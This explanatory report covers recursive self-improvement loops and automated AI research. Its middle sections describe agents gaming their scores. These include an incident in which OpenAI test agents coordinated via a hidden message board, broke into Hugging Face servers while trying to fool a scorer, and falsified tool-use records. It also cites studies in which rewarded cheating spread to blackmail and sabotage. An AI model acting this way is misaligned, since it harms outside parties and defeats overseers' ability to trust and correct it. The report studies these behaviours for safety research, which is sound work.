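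Anthropic's researchers could also pick the best of many methods, while each of the two research questions produced only one paper. Producing 150 papers per question might have yielded a good one, but someone would have had to identify it. The model that reviewed the finished papers never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have recognized a good one. Human experts needed days to grade a paper, which is too slow for a loop that generates hundreds.

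The agents in Lim and colleagues' study had a numerical target but rarely changed strategy, so a target is not enough by itself. Agents can use scores to compare only strategies that have been tried. Each agent in that study worked alone through a ten-hour run, and changing strategy could use up much of the remaining time. The agents in the August study began each attempt in a fresh session and could see how other agents' methods had scored. For two of the ten failures, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training after it produced better scores. Short experiments and shared results may have made it easier to abandon an unpromising approach, though neither study tested this directly.

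Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents' work on such problems may be convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study caught the errors, but they had already spent months on the same questions, which no one will have done for a new question.

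Wen and colleagues therefore expect the hardest part of alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. These evaluations must also cover the right problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and their agents would have no metric to optimize if a new kind of failure first appeared in a more capable model.

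## The Hugging Face break-in and reward hacking by frontier agents

The agents in the research experiments gamed their scores within the tasks they were given. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to game a cybersecurity test. The test was a capability evaluation, which measures what models can do, not a self-improvement loop, and nothing the agents did in it changed a model or its harness. But developers use the same kind of scored task to train models and choose between them, so similar gaming could misdirect a self-improvement loop.

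### What happened in July

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability does not allow a real attack, and it can be hard to tell which. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved.

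On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

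The message board gave the agents a shared, persistent memory. OpenAI found that such boards often began with a note that one agent had left for itself and others then discovered. Agents could build on one another's findings and divide up the work. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. METR concluded that together they reached results none of them could have reached alone.

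### What the agents were trying to do

Within about four hours, the agents had a general method for working out any task's flag without solving the task. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could make a false solution look genuine.

According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, and their main aim seems to have been to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online. Greenblatt found that the agents' most common reason was to learn about the scorer, but he also lists solutions, computing resources and credentials.

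OpenAI's version of the test did not include the extra check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of tool use. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent similarly removed its log markers. The falsifications METR found were small tests, which the agents said were meant to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

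METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may not capture everything that drove their behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

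### Who noticed, and what OpenAI paused

As early as late May, a team at OpenAI had seen one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. These agents were in training, not in the July test. When heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team repaired the affected system and evaluations resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant.

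Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the new message board. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

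OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring methods.

In response, OpenAI restricted access to the internal model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

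### How a false success can change the next model

A false success distorts the results of an evaluation, and in reinforcement learning it also makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found signs of this in an earlier training run that contributed to the internal model. Complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more frequent during the run, and training then reinforced them. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

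OpenAI thinks this training may have contributed to what the agents did in July. Repeating the training without the false rewards and running the same test again would settle the question, but OpenAI has not reported doing this.

A self-improvement loop can have the same effect without training if it builds later versions of an agent on one that gamed its score. The problem also extends beyond one company. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

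### Three estimates of one model's ability

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

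METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four cheating attempts are excluded. Depending on how cheating is counted, the same ten attempts could therefore put the time horizon below, above or exactly at the length of these tasks.

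None of the three methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved some of the tasks, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row is so wide.

METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment depended partly on the developer's own figures, since OpenAI had supplied the benchmark results.

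### How often research agents game their scores

METR's tasks were mostly about software. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covered research more broadly. It gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 tasks. The instructions told the agent to reach a passing score and neither suggested nor forbade cheating. An evaluator used the full record of each attempt and automatic checks to decide whether the agent had gamed the score.

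The agents did so in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, such as analysing an experiment or reproducing a published result. The rate was 2.9% on narrower tasks, which mostly involved making code faster or smaller. There were 105 cases in total, and every model gamed at least three tasks. More capable models did not clearly game tasks more or less often. The rank correlation between gaming and a general capability index was only 0.11 across 16 models.

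Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the tasks weak scorers, so these rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary research. In one task, an agent had to build an evaluation for a model. The model would score about 0.5 in a fair test, but the passing score was 0.75, and the scorer accepted whatever result the agent's evaluation produced. In another, the agent had to reproduce a claimed accuracy of 0.90, although an honest attempt reached only about 0.62.

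The narrow tasks had loopholes too, so weak scorers alone do not explain the difference between the two kinds of task. One possible explanation is that a programmer can often speed up slow code honestly, but no honest evaluation will turn a score of 0.5 into 0.75. Agents were in a similar position on the impossible ExploitGym tasks. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

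The timing of the cheating is consistent with this. In the 51 attempts where Huang and colleagues could identify when the cheating began, the median starting point was 71% of the way through. Many agents may have turned to a loophole only after ordinary work failed, although some may have taken that long to find one.

### Wasted effort or hidden progress

Reward hacking could limit self-improvement by wasting effort on false gains. The July agents spent days on work that could not raise their scores. Zhou's self-judging model became more convincing without becoming more accurate. If most of the gains a self-improvement loop keeps are false, the system will stop improving even if its score rises quickly.

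Most loops probably keep a mixture of real and false gains. Suppose a loop accepts ten changes that each raise the development score by 3 points, but four of them only game the test. The score rises by 30 points and real ability by 18. The loop is still making progress, but people cannot tell from the score how much.

This is the more worrying possibility, and the incident gives it some support. OpenAI's internal model became highly capable even though its training rewarded cheating. Gaming a hard test can also take skill. In trying to fool the scorer, the agents found unknown security flaws and coordinated work among hundreds of agents, and a model trained on such successes could get better at both.

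Reward hacking therefore slows a loop most when cheating is easy and teaches the model nothing useful. It is more dangerous when cheating is hard, because the loop may then select for abilities that nobody meant to develop or measure. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

METR took some reassurance in June from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, OpenAI would probably also detect more serious problems. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them. Monitoring failed for a simpler reason in the July incident, when the agents misbehaved where the monitors were not running.

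### Whether rewarded gaming leads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models rewarded for cheating on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Its instructions described possible cheats.

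The model learned to cheat almost every time. It also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by blackmailing someone to block a new monitoring system, or by framing a colleague for breaking the law. This increase did not appear in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to have caused it.

There is good evidence that such spread can happen, but the conditions were extreme. Ordinary training mixes honest successes with occasional cheats and does not usually explain how to cheat. The tests of misconduct were also staged, and another model graded them. In July, by contrast, the agents did serious harm, but nearly all of it was part of their attempt to pass the test.

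### What reduced the problem

Jose and Stastny found two remedies for the spread of misconduct: repairing the tests so that the model could not cheat, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Models trained with inoculation prompting still learned to cheat, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. This is probably because breaking a rule and following an unusual instruction teach a model different things about how to behave elsewhere.

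Inoculation prompting would not make a loop's score more accurate, because the cheating continues. It also has not worked every time. Golechha and colleagues, who also repeated the original experiment, found no measurable benefit with the models they tested.

Teaching a model about reward hacking before it learned to cheat was less successful. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when they questioned it, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models without this preparation. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, took the opposite approach and trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. The prepared models still learned to cheat when later training rewarded it. The same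 training raised the cheating rate of the model without preparation from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible programming tasks. The prepared models cheated less than the unprepared model on written tasks unlike those in training, but monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the programming tasks.

OpenAI's remedies include rewarding agents for reporting a broken task or stopping when they cannot solve it. The company also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and harness from its public ChatGPT service. This suggests the setting strongly affected the agents' behavior, but even a reduction this large may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once.

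Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the metrics outside the agent's control and recalculating results on data it has not seen. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at Meta, on a loop in which an agent designed benchmarks and tried to make them harder. The agent could have succeeded by exploiting weaknesses specific to the two models that attempted its tasks, so Li and colleagues also tested a third model whose results the agent never saw. With detailed human guidance, the first two models' scores on one benchmark fell to 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100, and the third scored 39.1, so the tasks were also hard for a model the agent had not designed them against. Because impossible tasks would also produce low scores, a separate judge had to check that each benchmark was valid, but the judge was the same model that had designed the benchmark.

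## How strong the loop is inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use their models to develop the next ones, and in 2026 both published figures on how much of this work the models do. People still take part at nearly every stage, so neither company has a closed loop. But the figures help show whether AI speeds up its own development and whether that speedup could compound.

### What Anthropic measures

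Most of these figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The last row comes from an index the company introduced in September.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Software traces each line to its author |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) | Count of lines |
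| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | Timed runs with correctness checks |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | About 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model judges each session |
| Research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | A Claude model rates each kind of task |

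The third row has the most reliable evaluator. Each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster while still passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. But the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

The last row covers far more of the research process. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By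 August, over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous. So much of the work was just below the "leads" level that a modest improvement in the models, or a slightly more generous rater, could have moved a large share of it up to that level.

Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness. The AI assistant in the census of published studies made many labeling errors, and its labels required simpler judgments than deciding who leads a research task.

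Anthropic checked for bias in a related experiment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not simply favour Claude, but the 64% figure covers only moments when the researcher had made a mistake.

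### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company has built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the hours worked by staff. Several agents may repeat the same work or pursue something useless, so a day of agent work is not equivalent to a day of human work.

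OpenAI also used an automatic classifier to measure how often agents succeeded, leaving out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, so people were still choosing what to work on.

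### Why more code or more experiments need not mean faster progress

As with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. Suppose half the work goes 12 times as fast and the other half stays the same. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or 1.85.

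At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown, so agents may not have caused the increase. The extra experiments also add less progress if each one is less likely to find something useful.

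METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies a large gain. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, they could complete twice as many projects and would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the extra code has some value of its own. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. But the models assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. One reader objected that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

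Surveying staff has problems too. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

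### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

Measuring how fast the models themselves improve is more informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from extra computing or other inputs.

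In August, Anthropic reported that it did not believe it had reached this threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, 2026). In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At that point, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, despite large increases in code and automation.

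METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, put the speed-up higher. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

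METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The pace had risen by 0.9 times its old level, so AI's part would be

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If the causes simply add up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above it. Part of the change since September comes from adding newer internal models to the data, and the later estimate is consistent with the earlier minimum of 1.5.

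The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is correct, part of the acceleration is an artefact of measurement.

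Outsiders cannot settle how strong the loop is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the findings but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, and promised a separate analysis by the company. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026).

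### The returns to research effort

A pace that has doubled once may not keep rising. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computing to reach a given level of ability.

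Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as much labour is available to do it, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

With r = 2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The formula therefore predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, though a real system would reach some physical limit first.

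With r = 0.5, the factor is 2^1, or 2. The doublings take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, so the fourth finishes 15 years after the start. AI still does all the research and improves itself every time, but progress keeps slowing. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

### Three estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do not assume that AI already does all the research. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. This happens if

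return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software efficiency > 1,

where each gain is a proportional one. The return to research corresponds to r. They estimate it at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, they use the logarithm of software efficiency and find that a 2.7-fold increase raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. Each extra point would therefore have to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

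To estimate the current figure, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9%. By this estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

The middle factor is the weakest part. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they have almost no direct evidence for it and that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure may be higher. Anthropic staff later reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would exceed the threshold if it came from a rise of less than about 4.5 index points, the reports were accurate, and research effort grew as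 much as personal productivity.

The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which software efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, the return would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, and the reported 9% would exceed it. Their conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

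Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his case comes from OpenAI's task data, in which its agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Based on benchmark results, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to achieve that rate on tasks of about 4 hours.

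This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how independently agents can do research. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because agents can speed up research a great deal even when people still have to correct them. A researcher who steps in once during an eight-hour task may still save most of a day's work.

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, such a multiple depends heavily on the reported productivity gain. With a fourfold gain, the loop needs to be 1.8 times as strong. With a 1.4-fold gain, the low end of a METR survey of technical workers that they cite, it needs to be about 7 times as strong, which is within Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much AI actually helps researchers.

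Cotra expects much faster progress. She reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and writes that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

That "if" is the weakest part of her forecast. METR's main evidence is one change in the rate of progress, which a loop with r below 1 could also produce. When AI first takes over a large share of the work, total research effort jumps and progress speeds up. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on what the next generation of models adds. METR's data cover about a year after the change, which is too short to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one.

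### Computing as a limit

The calculation with r assumes that better software lets the same chips support more research. The chips can run more agents, but the agents also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Extra agents add little if they mostly wait for experiments. An attempt to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

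Some improvements also work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it again to 20 changes nothing until the developer gets more computing.

Some evidence suggests that computing is already scarce. In August, new security rules cut the computing OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its strongest class of models by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, which suggests that researchers had plenty of other uses for it. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

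More capable models can also bring in money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in an extended version of their model, using a method developed by the forecaster Tom Davidson and others. With this loop, progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone were not enough to sustain the acceleration. This loop is slower because companies have to raise the money and build the data centres.

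### Where evaluation, memory, diversity and reward hacking enter the models

Cunningham and colleagues' equations have no separate terms for the four limits, but the limits can affect the quantities the equations do include. Unreliable evaluation and reward hacking both waste research effort, but acceleration depends on whether the wasted share grows. If 40% of all research effort is always wasted, every doubling takes 1.67 times as long (1/0.6), but the ratio between successive doubling times stays the same, so with r = 2 progress still accelerates.

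Suppose instead that the useful share of effort falls by 30% with every doubling. The factor for r = 2 then rises from 0.71 to

0.71 / 0.7 = 1.01,

and the acceleration disappears. The evidence on which case is more realistic is mixed. Huang and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's ability and how often it gamed research tasks, which suggests roughly constant waste. But Song and colleagues found that a more capable model's answers are harder for a given checker to filter, which suggests growing waste if the checker does not improve as well.

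Diversity affects how much extra agents contribute. If ten agents try the same idea, they may count as ten units of effort in the model, although nine of them add little. Historical estimates of r are based mostly on human researchers, who may have more varied ideas than copies of one AI model. Memory appears in the model only as an assumption that discoveries accumulate and remain available.

Limited computing power makes these problems harder to fix. Larger tests, repeated runs and a wider range of approaches all use chips that could otherwise train models or run more agents. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take little computing power to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. Progress could then come in a spurt that ends when the remaining gains require larger experiments.

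Reward hacking can also distort the measurements. METR's estimate and Cunningham and colleagues' threshold both use indices built from benchmarks. If developers increasingly train models to do well on such tests, the indices could rise faster than the models' ability to do research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure how much more productive researchers become with more capable models. Such a trial could give comparable teams the same budget and either an older or a newer model, then have their results assessed independently. This would be a swap test for a whole research organization.

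## Whether these limits keep the loops under human oversight

A loop can escape human oversight even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Oversight means that people can see what the loop is doing, judge it correctly, and stop or redirect it in time. Estimates of the loop's strength concern how fast capability grows, but oversight also depends on how many changes people have to check, how good their evidence is, and how soon they notice a mistake.

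### The case that the limits protect oversight

Loops tend to stall without outside signals. In the Mirror Loop experiment, models that revised their own work soon did little more than reword it, and Zhou's self-judging model did not become more accurate. If people supply the tests, labels or data that a loop needs, they can also withhold them.

People also still choose what is worth evaluating. In a 2026 RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. If gains come slowly, people also have time to study one system before the next arrives.

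Different people hold different parts of this argument. Zenil argues that a loop without fresh data must decay, and Naam thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who see current systems as ordinary tools in work that people direct. Anthropic takes a more cautious view, that the evidence points to a future in which AI does much of the development while people set directions and judge results. A stall would give governments and societies more time to adapt, but Anthropic considers one unlikely.

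These limits don't guarantee human oversight, because a loop can need an outside signal without needing a person. Once someone has written AlphaEvolve's evaluation function, for example, the loop can run on its own for weeks. People have more control where no such function exists, as with research papers, unless developers use models as judges instead.

### The case that they do not

People usually judge a loop by the same scores that steer it. If the evaluator accepts wrong answers, the loop keeps them and people see a rising score. Bowkis and colleagues warn of a version of this problem in automated alignment research.

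A fault can also survive after people correct its source. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system with an editable meta agent. The benchmark included tasks with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for and software should normally refuse. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks that the search had not used, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Insecure code can still complete a task, so a score that counts only completed tasks would not reveal the fault.

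Pu and colleagues conclude that changing the improver may invalidate earlier checks, and that a system able to modify its own auditing or rollback procedures could undermine oversight. In the studies they reviewed, researchers who tested modified improvers looked more at capability gains than at whether constraints still held and people could still intervene.

A loop can also run fast rounds while improving slowly. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposes measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize how serious it could be. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's security alert took 11 days. In that time, a loop that keeps one change a day adds 11 changes that may build on an undetected fault, and a loop that keeps one an hour adds 264. People have to check all of these changes,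 even if they barely raise the score.

Developers are also working to remove each limit. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators, Recuris improves memory, and Anthropic has assigned agents different research directions to keep their ideas varied. A more accurate evaluator helps both the loop and the people overseeing it, whereas better memory or more varied ideas mainly give those people more to check.

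Anthropic worries that rare misalignment in current models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. According to an article in the National Law Review, most governance frameworks assume that a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene while intervention still matters. Recursive self-improvement weakens this assumption, the article argues, because the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one.

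These limits could make an intelligence explosion less likely without making any particular loop safe. Evidence that loops level off is about how capable they can become, but the certificate experiment shows that even a modest loop can pass on a fault.

### The review problem

Someone has to review Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. The attention each line receives changes by

growth in review hours / growth in code.

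If the number of lines grows eightfold and review hours stay constant, each line gets one-eighth of the review time. Suppose a reviewer used to spend two hours a day on 250 lines, or about 29 seconds per line. With 2,000 lines, this falls to 3.6 seconds, and restoring the old level would take 16 hours a day. Review hours have probably risen, since engineers now direct and review more than they type. If review time tripled to six hours a day, each line would get about 11 seconds, or three-eighths of the original time.

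Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. This does little to ease the review problem, because someone still has to read a line to find out that it is redundant. But some code needs closer review than the rest. An error in the code that scores a model can distort many later decisions, while one in a rarely used internal tool may hardly matter.

Anthropic's bottleneck in human review is partly reassuring, because changes still wait for people. But a company could clear the queue by having people read less carefully. Cao warns that engineers who cannot check agents' work in time may become "rubber stamps". One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

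An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. People had missed these bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human checks. But suppose eight times as much code contains eight times as many such bugs. If the reviewer removes a third of them,

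8 × 2/3 = 5.3

times as many still get through. Anthropic also describes the bugs it caught as mistakes by human engineers. The reviewer may do worse on code that Claude wrote, because writer and reviewer may share blind spots, as Zhou's models did.

Investigators are also short of time. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the July incident at 30 seconds each would take one person about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, far longer than the investigators had.

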